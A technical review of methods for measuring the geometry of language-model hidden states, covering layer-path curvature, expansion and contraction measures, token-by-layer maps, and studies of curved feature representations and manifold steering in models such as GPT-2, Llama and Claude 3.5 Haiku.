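Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, looked at thousands of layer paths together. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into passages of 50 tokens, ran them through a 24-layer version of GPT-2, and followed the last token of each passage through the layers. The paths formed a tight bundle around a common average path in the 1,024-dimensional space.

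Sarfati and colleagues tested how many dimensions the paths need by keeping only the leading principal components of the states after each layer and measuring the effect on the model's output probabilities. With 256 components, the probabilities differed from the originals by about 10 per cent as much as the probabilities for unrelated passages differ from each other. The components rotate slowly from layer to layer, so no single set of 256 directions works for the whole path. Sarfati and colleagues therefore describe the paths as lying on a curved manifold of about 256 dimensions. This figure counts the directions needed for prediction, so it isn't directly comparable with Mabrok's estimates of about 20 for the local dimension within a layer.

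They could also predict later states from earlier ones by rotating and stretching the whole bundle and adding random noise, whose variance grew by about 20 per cent per layer. A linear classifier could barely tell the predicted states from real ones, with accuracies between 46 and 61 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The same description fitted Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, except in the earliest layers of all four and around the last layer of the Mistral and Llama 3.2 models.

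Random tokens produced a bundle of paths close to the one for real text, although a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. Much of a layer path's shape therefore comes from the model, regardless of the input. When Sarfati and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights to random values, the paths were straight and nearly parallel. When they reset only the second half of the layers, the states stopped travelling after layer 12 and diffused around their positions. So layer paths do not bend in every network. They should bend when the layers add updates in different directions, which training appears to cause here.

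The untrained model's paths appeared straight in a plot of a few leading directions, and such plots can mislead. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* shows that a random walk plotted along its first two principal components traces a smooth parabola. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which compresses texts into vectors by gradual optimisation, compared the paths of those vectors with random walks with the same step sizes. In smaller models, the real paths needed 82 to 89 per cent as many dimensions as the random ones, so most of their apparent low dimensionality came from adding up steps.

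### Comparing layer paths between texts

Most of a layer path's turning may be the same for every text. Suppose each layer's update has a part of length 3 that is the same for all texts and a part of length 1 that depends on the text. If the shared parts of two successive updates are perpendicular to each other and to the text-dependent parts, the path turns by 84 degrees when the text-dependent parts point the same way and by 96 degrees when they point in opposite directions. The average of 90 degrees comes from the model, and only the variation of a few degrees around it depends on the text, so measuring that variation requires comparing texts.

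Di Sipio and colleagues made such a comparison with 50 sets of three sentences. In one set, BERT processed "They went to the river bank yesterday", the same sentence without "river", and the same sentence without "yesterday". Removing "river", which settles the meaning of "bank", changed the turning angles along the path of "bank" by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.02 for removing "yesterday". If the angles are in radians, these changes are about 3 degrees and 1 degree. Removing "river" also moved the final states further apart, to a cosine distance of 0.20, compared with 0.07 for "yesterday".

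Di Sipio and colleagues compare this to the bending of starlight by the sun. Removing "river" also moves "bank" to an earlier position, while removing "yesterday" does not, so the experiment would be more convincing if the control removed a word before "bank" that doesn't indicate which meaning is intended, such as "old" in "the old bank".

*Curved Inference* also compares matched texts, using 20 sets of prompts. Each set has a neutral version and four versions whose wording adds a moderate or strong, positive or negative tone. In one set, the reader should practise a delivery "repeatedly", "eagerly", "passionately", "nervously" or "desperately". The models were Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b.

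The study measures curvature in the textbook sense, as turning per unit length. For three successive states it takes the average step, v = (x₃ − x₁)/2, and the change from one step to the next, a = x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁. The curvature is

κ = √(|a|²|v|² − (a·v)²) / |v|³,

with lengths and products computed under the unembedding metric WᵀW. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) in ordinary coordinates this gives 0.72, close to the Menger curvature of 0.63. The approximation is worse for sharper bends. When two equal steps meet at 90 degrees, κ is exactly twice the Menger curvature.

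| Version of the prompt | Mean κ, Gemma3-1b | Mean κ, LLaMA3.2-3b |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.0000372 | 0.0743 |
| Moderate negative | 0.0000366 | 0.0745 |
| Strong negative | 0.0000377 | 0.0750 |
| Moderate positive | 0.0000372 | 0.0745 |
| Strong positive | 0.0000370 | 0.0748 |

The largest difference from a neutral prompt is about 1 per cent in LLaMA and under 2 per cent in Gemma. The study also averaged the size of the changes, ignoring their direction. For positive prompts in LLaMA, the average for curvature rose from 0.0063 with moderate wording to 0.0085 with strong wording (p = 0.006). The same comparison for step length gave p = 0.016. Neither measure showed a significant difference for negative prompts in LLaMA or for any prompts in Gemma. After multiplying the p-values by eight to allow for the eight comparisons, the curvature result is just below 0.05 and the step-length result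 is well above it.

Stronger wording changed the path more, but did not consistently make it bend more. Strong positive wording raised LLaMA's mean curvature by only 0.0005, while the average absolute change was 17 times as large. Most of the changes must therefore have cancelled out, with curvature rising at some tokens and layers and falling at others.

The gap between the models is probably due largely to scale. LLaMA's curvature is about 2,000 times Gemma's, which *Curved Inference* interprets as strong bending in one model and weak bending in the other. But the reported changes in step length are 400 to 600 times larger in Gemma. If that reflects the general scale of the two models' states, it accounts for most of the gap, because κ has units of inverse length. For the same reason, shorter steps with unchanged angles give higher curvature. This helps explain why curvature peaked in early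 layers, where steps tend to be shorter. It also helps explain the correlation of −0.89 between curvature and step length in LLaMA, which *Curved Inference* interprets as a possible internal budget that trades distance against reorientation.

*Curved Inference* shows that compressing hidden states before measuring curvature can distort the result. An earlier version of its analysis reduced the states to a few dimensions with UMAP, a method for plotting high-dimensional data. The resulting angles had a median correlation with the original angles of only 0.47 in Gemma and −0.25 in LLaMA.

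The study did not test synonym swaps, scrambled prompts or randomly weighted models, and it lists these omissions among its limitations. The synonym swaps matter most, because replacing any word changes the states that follow it. Replacing "repeatedly" with "regularly" would show how much the path changes when the tone does not, and the effect of "desperately" would have to be larger than that to be attributed to tone. For each pair of prompts, researchers should compare the same token position and layer, and report angles and step lengths separately so that a change in scale isn't mistaken for a change in bending.

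## Measuring expansion and constraint and drawing them token by token

Expansion and constraint describe whether a group of nearby hidden states moves apart or draws together, whereas path measures follow one state at a time. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of either term. Some use "expansion" for the growth of all distances with depth, and others for rising variance over the turns of a conversation. The same layer can expand under one reasonable measure and contract under another, so a map of expansion means little unless readers know which measure was used.

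### What existing token maps plot

As of October 2026, no published tool appears to colour tokens by expansion and constraint under those names, though several maps look as if they do. AIRI's online tool *LLM-Microscope* draws a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token. The user chooses what the colours represent, and one option is how nonlinear each layer's transformation is. A nonlinear layer can spread states apart or draw them together, so this colour doesn't indicate expansion.

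The blog post *When Tokens Bend* (futurisold, 2025) colours the tokens of a GPT-4o essay by "curvature" without using any hidden states. The curvature is that of a bumpy sphere built from the probabilities OpenAI supplied for up to 20 candidates per token. A token's place in the text sets its longitude, its probability sets its latitude and its entropy adds height. The post reports high curvature wherever entropy is low and suggests that the hidden state turns sharply there. But the construction favours this pattern, because a sphere of radius r has curvature 1/r² and higher entropy means a larger radius.

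A forum post, *LLM "curving" via prompting*, presents maps of "gravity wells" in Gemma 3 12B without defining the plotted quantities. One commenter asks whether the maps come from generated text, output probabilities or hidden states, since only hidden states could support a claim about the model's internal geometry.

### The spread and dimension of neighbours

The most direct measure compares a state's neighbourhood before and after a layer. The researcher finds the states nearest to a given state before the layer, then divides their average distance from it after the layer by their average distance before it. A ratio above 1 means expansion and a ratio below 1 means constraint. To remove any growth that all the states share, the researcher can first divide each layer's distances by that layer's average distance.

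Choosing the neighbours at the earlier layer biases the ratio upwards, because states that happen to be close at one layer are usually farther apart at the next. Suppose 1,000 states evenly fill a 20-dimensional ball, and the next layer rearranges them at random in a ball of the same size. The ten states originally nearest the centre end up about 26 per cent farther from it on average, although the cloud hasn't grown. Choosing the neighbours at the later layer biases the ratio downwards. Researchers can avoid both biases by choosing neighbours on other grounds, such as by using paraphrases of the same sentence.

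Counting the directions in which the neighbours vary can give a different answer from measuring their distances. A common way to count them is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the principal components. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2 effective directions, and variances of 1, 1 and 1 give 3. If a layer changed the first set into the second, it would halve the total variance, which is constraint, but raise the dimension from 2 to 3, which is expansion.

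### How a layer stretches small changes

A layer's Jacobian gives a measure of expansion without using neighbours. The Jacobian is the matrix that converts a small change in the layer's input into the resulting change in its output. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks changes along a set of perpendicular directions.

Suppose a layer acting on two-dimensional states has singular values of 2 and 0.5. A circle of states with radius 0.01 becomes an ellipse with semi-axes of 0.02 and 0.005. The layer shows no expansion or contraction when measured by area, because 2 × 0.5 = 1. It expands by a factor of 2 when measured by its largest singular value, and by a factor of 1.46 when measured by the root mean square of the two.

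In GPT-2 XL, the Jacobian from a token's old state to its new one has 1,600 singular values, but Mabrok's estimates suggest that real states vary locally in only about 20 directions. Most of the singular values may therefore describe changes that real text rarely produces. A researcher can restrict the calculation to the estimated tangent space, but estimating that space again requires neighbouring states. This Jacobian also omits the effect of changes to earlier tokens, which attention carries forward.

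Golden (2025, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*) computed a related matrix for whole models. For a given text, Golden froze the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step, and the nonlinear factor in each MLP. With these fixed, the output is a linear function of the input embeddings. The matrix of that function, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian, reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. The method worked on models from six families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with up to 70 billion parameters.

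The detached Jacobians had only a few large singular values. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B's most likely next token was "most", and the leading output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "one". Golden proposes using the singular values to measure the local dimension of the manifolds involved in prediction.

However, the detached Jacobian doesn't describe what happens to neighbouring states. Golden notes that the match holds only at the exact input used to compute the Jacobian. For example, the activation function Swish multiplies a number x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = 2, the second factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Freezing that factor gives a slope of 0.88, which looks like contraction. But an input of 2.1 gives 1.87, so the true slope is about 1.1 and nearby inputs move apart.

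Reproducing a single output is also a weak test of a matrix. For any input vector x and output vector y, the matrix yxᵀ/|x|² turns x into y exactly, whatever the model does to other inputs. Measuring expansion requires the ordinary Jacobian, computed without freezing any part of the model.

### Ollivier–Ricci curvature

Ollivier–Ricci curvature compares the distance between two points with the distance between their surroundings. If a heap of sand of total weight 1 is spread around each point, the Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one heap into the other. For points a distance d apart, the curvature is 1 − W/d.

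A token's attention weights are a natural choice for its heap, because they are positive and add up to 1. Suppose token A is at position 0 on a line, token B is at position 1, and A attends only to itself. If B gives 0.2 of its attention to A and 0.8 to itself, then 0.8 of the sand has to move a distance of 1, so W is 0.8. The curvature is +0.2, which means contraction. If B instead gives 0.7 to itself and 0.3 to a token at position 2, then W is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. The curvature is −0.3, which means expansion.

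In a 2026 workshop paper, *The Geometrical and Topological Signature of Transformers*, Khan applied this measure to attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. In GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium, attention became more contractive with depth. Khan also used persistent homology, a method that tracks clusters and loops in a set of points as the distance allowed for linking them grows. Loops became shorter-lived in deeper layers, while the coarse cluster structure persisted. Both models are small and from the same family, so the trend may not hold for others.

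A single curvature value for a whole attention head depends on how its pairs of tokens are summarised. *Curvature of basis exchange walks* (2025), a mathematics paper, defines the curvature κ of a random process by requiring that W be at most (1 − κ)d for every pair of points, so the worst pair determines κ. *Modern aspects of Markov chains* (2025) reviews the theorem that links this bound to a guaranteed rate of contraction. Khan instead estimates a low quantile of the curvature, which is less sensitive to outliers but leaves out the worst pairs and so doesn't give the same guarantee. Khan therefore also tests directly whether the heads bring random distributions closer together.

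Contraction can also occur because tokens attend to the same target. Attention heads in trained models often put much of their weight on the first token. If two tokens each give it 90 per cent of their attention, at most 10 per cent of the attention weight has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and the curvature will usually be high whatever the text is about.

Negative curvature doesn't necessarily mean that hidden states move apart. Suppose a token at 0 splits its attention equally between tokens at −3 and 3, while a token at 1 attends only to itself. W is 3 and the curvature is −2, yet the attention-weighted averages are 0 and 1, as far apart as the tokens were. The layer then multiplies the averages by a learned matrix, adds the result to the residual stream and applies the MLP, so the final states could end up closer together or farther apart.

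The same formula has a different meaning when applied to a fixed set of states. *HELM* (2025) connected final-layer token states to their nearest neighbours and found negative curvatures that varied widely between tokens. Those values describe how the states are arranged at one layer, not whether a layer moved them apart. *On the Ricci Curvature of Attention Maps and Transformers Training and Robustness* treated attention maps as weighted graphs and associated more frequent positive curvature with greater robustness. This curvature does not measure expansion between layers either.

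### Sensitivity of the output

Output sensitivity measures how much a token's hidden state affects a prediction. To compute it, a researcher nudges the state by the same small amount along each coordinate in turn, records how much the next-token probabilities change at a chosen position, and adds up the squares of these changes.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, define the score for token s at layer ℓ as

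κ = tr(HᵀFH), with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

Here H is the Jacobian from that token's state to the scores at the chosen position, p is the list of output probabilities at that position, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This extends the Fisher metric described above to the states of earlier tokens.

The score that Mudarisov and colleagues call a curvature describes a graph of the model's loss, not the shape of the hidden states. The graph shows how far the output probabilities depart from the originals, measured by KL divergence, when a state is altered. It is zero at the original state and rises around it like a bowl, and the score measures how steeply the bowl curves upwards. States on a flat plane can therefore have high scores if the output depends strongly on them, and states on a tight circle can have scores of zero if the later layers ignore them.

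The score, like distances under the Fisher metric, shrinks when the model is confident, so a confident prediction tends to produce low scores across the whole text.

Mudarisov and colleagues tested the approach on ten models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. They pushed hidden states by equal amounts along the directions calculated to affect the output most and along the remaining directions. At almost every layer, pushes along the sensitive directions changed the predictions by orders of magnitude more, and the gap typically widened in later layers. Some gap was inevitable because the researchers chose the sensitive directions for their calculated effect, but the experiment shows that the calculation remains useful for pushes of measurable size.

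In a separate test, the researchers used the local formula to predict the effect of random pushes. It predicted the KL divergence well for pushes of moderate size but did much worse for the ordinary training loss. That loss usually has a slope at the original state, so a small push changes it mainly through the slope rather than the curvature.

The scores also helped identify token updates that a model could skip. When Mudarisov and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 5 to 30 per cent, predictions worsened much less than when they removed updates at random. Choosing updates by attention weight worked almost as well. The benefit of adding the measure to the training of compressed models was less certain. It improved results in 8, 9 and 10 of 14 matched comparisons under three training objectives, and chance alone would give at least 10 improvements out of 14 about 9 per cent of the time.

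Computing the full matrix HᵀFH for every token would take a lot of compute, but random vectors of +1s and −1s give an estimate of its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. For a matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), vᵀMv is 7 when v is (1, 1) and 3 when v is (1, −1). The average is 5, which equals the trace, 2 + 3. In a real model, a few random vectors give an approximate value, and more vectors make it more precise.

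Each position's prediction has its own sensitivity map. Tokens after that position score zero because a left-to-right model can't use them. After the last layer, earlier tokens also score zero because no attention remains to carry their information to that position. These zeros come from the model's structure and would appear for any text.

### From a measure to a map

The invented values below show how to calculate one row of a token-by-layer map for the sentence "The bridge was closed." The row compares the spread of each token's neighbours before and after one layer.

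| Token | Distance before | Distance after | Log ratio | Expected log ratio | Difference | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | Left out | Left out | – | – | – | – |
| bridge | 20 | 24 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| was | 16 | 20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| closed | 20 | 22 | 0.14 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −1.5 |
| . | 15 | 21 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 2.1 |

The researcher extracts the sentence's hidden states at both layers, along with states from many other texts to supply neighbours. The log ratio is the base-2 logarithm of a token's distance to its neighbours at the later layer divided by that distance at the earlier layer, so a doubling gives +1 and a halving gives −1. The null, or expected log ratio, is the average for control tokens in other texts, matched for position and frequency. It includes the general growth of distances and the bias from choosing neighbours at the earlier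 layer.

Subtracting the expected value leaves the part that is unusual for that kind of token. The researcher then divides this difference by the standard deviation of the same differences among the control tokens at that layer (0.08 in this example), which puts all layers on a common scale. Finally, the researcher places each value under its token and chooses the colours.

Once the null is subtracted, a negative score means only that a token's neighbours spread less than expected. "Closed" scores −1.5, although its neighbours moved 10 per cent farther apart. The legend should therefore read "less expansion than matched tokens", and the raw ratios should accompany the map.

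Good controls also match the token's role. The full stop has the highest value in the table, but this may be typical of punctuation, so its controls should all be full stops. A reply to the forum post *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs* recommends checking how much simple properties can explain before interpreting a pattern. These properties include token position, entropy, closeness to punctuation and the boundaries of the chat template.

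### Missing values, first tokens and look-ahead

Some tokens have no value, and the map should show them in a separate colour such as grey. The first two tokens of a text have no completed turn, and the three-turn average that King and colleagues use starts at the fifth token. With this average, only the full stop in the example sentence would have a value. Adding some text before the sentence gives the other tokens values too.

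*Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) assigns zero to tokens with no outgoing links, including the first token. This is practical for a classifier, but on a map it would make missing values look like neutral results. The study's measure also gives exactly 2 to any link from a reasoning step's final token to the first token, whatever the step's content.

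The first token often needs to be left out even when its value can be computed. ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* found that hidden states at the first position have very large norms in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. In LLaMA, this happened when most tokens in the vocabulary were placed first, not just the special marker that normally begins its texts. Removing the marker therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the next token becomes the first.

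Look-ahead occurs when the value drawn at one token depends on a later token. For example, the turn at "bridge" can't be computed until the model has read "was". Drawing it at "bridge" is fine for describing the finished path, but in a test of whether curvature predicts the next token, the value would already contain information about that token. Drawing each turn at the last token it uses avoids this problem, and here it moves the value from "bridge" to "was".

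Look-ahead can enter in less obvious ways too. BERT processes the whole text at once, so every one of its hidden states may reflect later words. Even in a left-to-right model, standardising values across a whole sentence uses later tokens, as does choosing neighbours from the rest of the text. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* notes that later tokens can also change the curvature of earlier ones in an attention graph by adding links to them. The simplest check is to cut the text off after a token and recompute that token's value. If the value doesn't depend on look-ahead, it stays the same apart from rounding.

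### Colour scales

Di Sipio and colleagues mapped BERT's layer-path angles for a 69-word paragraph, colouring angles below 90 degrees blue and those above 90 degrees red. This colour scale can make noise look like a pattern. The angles between unrelated directions in BERT's 768-dimensional space typically differ from 90 degrees by only about 2 degrees, yet they would make the map half blue and half red. The strongest bend in the paragraph was at the word "to", which Di Sipio and colleagues interpret as a sign that light function words can be critical junctures. Some word in any paragraph must have the largest value, so this interpretation needs a comparison with other uses of "to" and with a null.

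Scaling the colours separately for each layer causes a similar problem. A layer whose angles run from 89 to 91 degrees will look as varied as one whose angles run from 60 to 120. A single extreme value, by contrast, hides real differences. If 99 values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the first token has a value of 60, the standard deviation of all 100 is about 6. Standardisation then reduces an unusual value of 3 to about 0.4.

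A safer scale has white at the null value, the same limits for every layer, and a neutral colour for values within the range that chance would produce. Even then, in a map of 5 tokens and 24 layers, about 5 of the 120 cells would lie more than two standard deviations from the null by chance if the values followed a normal distribution. Each layer starts from the previous layer's state, so these cells may also form vertical streaks that look meaningful.

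### What two-dimensional projections can show

Some maps draw each hidden state as a dot instead of a cell in a grid. This requires reducing hundreds or thousands of coordinates to two, which inevitably distorts distances. For example, 21 points can all be the same distance from one another in 20 dimensions, but at most three can in a plane.

Principal component analysis keeps the two directions with the most variance. It never makes two states look farther apart than they are, but states that appear close may be far apart in the directions it leaves out. It can also greatly change angles. Steps of (1, 0, 10) and (1, 0, −10) form a turn of about 169 degrees, but the path looks straight once the third coordinate is removed. Di Sipio and colleagues don't make clear whether they calculated the angles in their paragraph map before or after such a projection.

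UMAP links each state to its nearest neighbours and arranges the dots so that linked states stay close together. It also adjusts for how tightly the states are packed around each point, so a dense group and a sparse one can appear about the same size, which makes UMAP a poor way to show expansion or constraint. The distances between groups are also unreliable, and the picture can change with the number of neighbours and the minimum spacing between dots. Separate plots for two layers may differ only because UMAP arranged each one independently.

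Projections are more useful for finding groups and outliers. For example, ICLR Blogposts found that the outputs of attention and the MLP formed clearly separate groups across the middle layers. A researcher can check these groups in the original space with a test such as whether a classifier separates them in new texts. To compare layers, the researcher should fit one set of principal components and use it for every layer.

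Measurements should use the original vectors, as in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026), which computes path length and curvature in the full space. A plot can then position the dots using a projection and colour them by the full-space measurement.

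## Checking curvature measures on features of known shape

An estimator can recover the curvature of an artificial circle and still fail on hidden states, which have many more dimensions and uneven noise. A curve inside a real model gives a better check. To find one, researchers pick a quantity with a known value at every token, such as the number of characters since the last line break, and average the hidden states for each value. If these averages form a bent curve, and moving a state along it changes the model's output as expected, a reliable estimator should detect the bend in the same states.

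### How a model tracks the length of a line

In text wrapped to a fixed width, a line breaks when the next word won't fit. A language model receives only tokens, so to predict the break it must estimate the current line's length, the width of earlier lines and the length of the next word. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped a collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

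The researchers then averaged the hidden states after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components explained 95 per cent of the variance among these averages. In those six dimensions, the averages formed a twisting curve that looked like a helix when plotted on the first three components.

A linear probe on the states after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. A curve can bend and still allow a fit this good. For example, the height of a point on a helix rises steadily as the helix winds, so a probe that reads only the height recovers the position exactly.

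Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve through ten "features", which are directions that an automated method found in the model's activity. Each feature was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the count grew. For most counts, two features were active, and combining them reproduced the curve with slight kinks.

### Why the curve bends

If a model stored counts as different lengths along one direction, normalisation would make them nearly indistinguishable. Placing them on a straight line that misses the origin separates them better, but the directions from the origin to points on that line span less than 180 degrees. A curve that winds through several dimensions can be much longer, which leaves more room between neighbouring counts.

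The bending has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Ideally, the vector for each count would resemble those for nearby counts and be perpendicular to all the others, but 150 counts would then need many dimensions. To see what happens with fewer, the researchers arranged such vectors in a circle and computed the best approximation in five dimensions. If each vector originally resembles only its closest neighbours, the cosine between two points an angle θ apart is then close to

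(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5.

The cosine similarity between two points falls from 1 when they are 0 degrees apart to 0 at 72 degrees and −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then climbs to 0.2 at 180 degrees. Neighbouring points are 1.4 times as far apart as on an ordinary circle of unit vectors, and the curve turns through about 664 degrees in one circuit instead of 360. The vectors in Claude 3.5 Haiku show the same fall and rise in similarity. Cosine similarity is therefore a poor guide to how far apart two counts are, except for the nearest counts.

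### Turning one curve to line up with another

The model stores the width of earlier lines on a second curve, at line-break tokens. An attention head compares states on the two curves by multiplying each by a learned matrix and taking the dot product of the results. A high dot product makes the head attend to the line break.

Suppose both curves were circles on which each character took up 2 degrees. A count of 42 would lie at 84 degrees and a width of 50 at 100 degrees. If a head rotated the counts by 16 degrees, a count of 42 would line up with a width of 50, and a count of 72 with a width of 80. The dot product of the rotated count and the width would peak when eight characters remained, whatever the width. If the model stored both numbers as lengths along one direction, the dot product would be proportional to 42 × 50 and would grow with either number.

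Gurnee and colleagues found several attention heads that rotate the count curve by different amounts. One head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of the heads' outputs separated them. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary identified line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

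The bend in the count curve also comes from several heads together. In the model's first layer, each important head's output lies almost on a straight line, and only the sum of these outputs is strongly curved. Measuring one head's output would miss most of the bend, so the residual stream is the right place to run an estimator.

### Evidence that the model uses the curve

When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the count subspace from the states at one early layer, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. As a baseline, they deleted a random subspace of the same size.

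A more precise experiment used a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and whose next word was "aluminum". At the last two tokens and in three early layers, the researchers subtracted the average state for the true character count and added the average for another count. This change, made within the six-dimensional subspace, was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

They also tried to cause errors by changing the model's input. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 without it. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect. The strings that disrupted the prediction most also tended to draw the counting heads' attention away from the line breaks.

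Together these experiments are good evidence that position on the curve affects the output. But they cover only one task in one model, whose weights Anthropic has not released. For outside researchers, Gurnee and colleagues provide maps of the features involved in the same task in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B.

### Steering along fitted curves

The curves for days, months, letters and ages are easier to study because they appear in an open model. For the Goodfire-led study *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They took the last token's state after layer 28 of 32, kept 64 principal components and averaged the states for each correct answer. They fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through every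 average. They also took the square roots of the model's output probabilities, so that ordinary distance would measure the difference between two distributions, and fitted a similar curve to the results.

To steer from one answer to another, they replaced the hidden state with each of 50 points along a path and recorded the output probabilities. They tested two paths, one along the fitted curve and one along a straight line. The table shows how far the outputs departed from the output curve in total along each path, and includes two other comparisons explained below.

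| Task | Departure: curved path | Departure: straight path | Distance correlation: along curve | Distance correlation: straight line | R²: optimised path | R²: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

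On the curved path, probability moved steadily from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more probable than any day. The departure was 2.8 times larger on average for the straight path.

Part of that gap may come from how much of the state each path replaced, rather than from curvature. Wurgaft and colleagues changed only the 64 components of each prompt's state on the curved path, but on the straight path they replaced the entire state with a point between two averages, which also erased other information about the prompt. A straight path confined to the same 64 components would be a fairer comparison.

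The distance correlations compare distances between answers in the hidden states with distances along the output curve. The values near 1 are weak evidence of a shared shape, because bending a curve doesn't change distances along it. Any two curves with the same answers in the same order and at roughly even spacing would correlate almost perfectly. The lower values for straight-line distance are more informative, since straight-line distance and distance along the curve would agree if the hidden states lay on a straight line.

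The best evidence comes from Wurgaft and colleagues, who worked backwards from the model's outputs. They started with a straight path and adjusted it until the outputs followed the output curve. The optimised paths moved towards the fitted curve of hidden states, even though the search didn't use that curve. The R² columns show how closely the optimised paths and the original straight lines match it. The optimised paths match it well for days, months and letters, but only moderately for ages.

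The choice between a straight and a curved path matters less for nearby answers. On an ideal circle of seven days, the route along the circle is 3 per cent longer than the straight line for neighbouring days and 38 per cent longer for days three apart. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers models between personas, recommends using this kind of ratio of curved to straight length to judge when a curved path will help. When the ratio is close to 1, the two paths nearly coincide.

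### The gaps between the days

Seven averages can't show whether the model has hidden states between them, because a spline through the averages fills the gaps either way. The curvature of a circle through three neighbouring averages is also the same either way.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the gaps between days on the weekday ring are empty. They moved Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states around the ring in equal steps at layer 2, and the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. The output changed more smoothly when they steered at layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had worked. Gupta and colleagues expect late layers to represent the coming output more than the day itself, so smoothness there is weaker evidence of a continuous concept.

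They also tested whether anything occupies the gaps between weekdays on the ring. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the weekday's state by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Steering along the ring barely changed the hour the model predicted, although steering in another direction changed it by one or two hours. In tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday, the states formed seven clusters with gaps between them.

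The days of the week are arranged in a circle, but this circle is a poor test for a local estimator. A neighbourhood inside the Monday cluster contains almost none of the circle, so an estimator that finds no curvature there may be right. Character counts are a better test because the hidden states for neighbouring counts overlap. Gurnee and colleagues' probes for the count were typically off by about five characters, so the states fill the curve instead of forming 150 separate clusters.

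### Curves for a continuous quantity

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a continuous quantity, the mean of a normal distribution. They gave Llama 3.2 lists of whole numbers drawn from the distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers held the standard deviation at 100, varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, and fitted a spline through the average hidden state for each mean.

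The averages formed a smooth curve. Linear probes identified the mean with 0.87 to 0.99 accuracy, depending on the layer, but a probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 worked only for means near those values. This fits a curve whose direction changes along its length.

Sarfati and colleagues added half the difference between the average states for 300 and 700 to shift the model's output from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. The mean moved, but the spread became much larger than 100. Following the spline instead kept the spread much closer to 100.

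A straight path doesn't have to widen the distribution. In a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the mean μ affects the log probability of a number x only through the term μx/σ² and a constant. Averaging the ideal scores for means of 300 and 700 therefore gives the scores for a mean of 500 with the same spread. If the end states have equal length, the model's final normalisation could only narrow the distribution. A model with ideal scores could therefore store the mean along a straight line. The widening suggests that Llama's scores depart from the ideal, probably at numbers far from the mean, where probabilities are tiny.

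The curve for the mean also interacts with the curve for the spread. When Sarfati and colleagues added the two curves to predict the states for new combinations of mean and spread, the predictions didn't match the true averages. Subtracting one feature's curve from a state may therefore change the other features too.

### Why a strongly bent feature can look flat

These curves seem to conflict with Mabrok's finding that neighbourhoods of hidden states are almost flat, with residuals of about 10⁻⁵. That estimate has its own weaknesses, but both results could be correct.

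Gurnee and colleagues' figure of 95 per cent refers to the variance among average hidden states, each taken over many texts with the same character count. Averaging removes most of the variation unrelated to the count. A single hidden state also reflects the word, its grammar and the topic, and these may account for nearly all of its variance.

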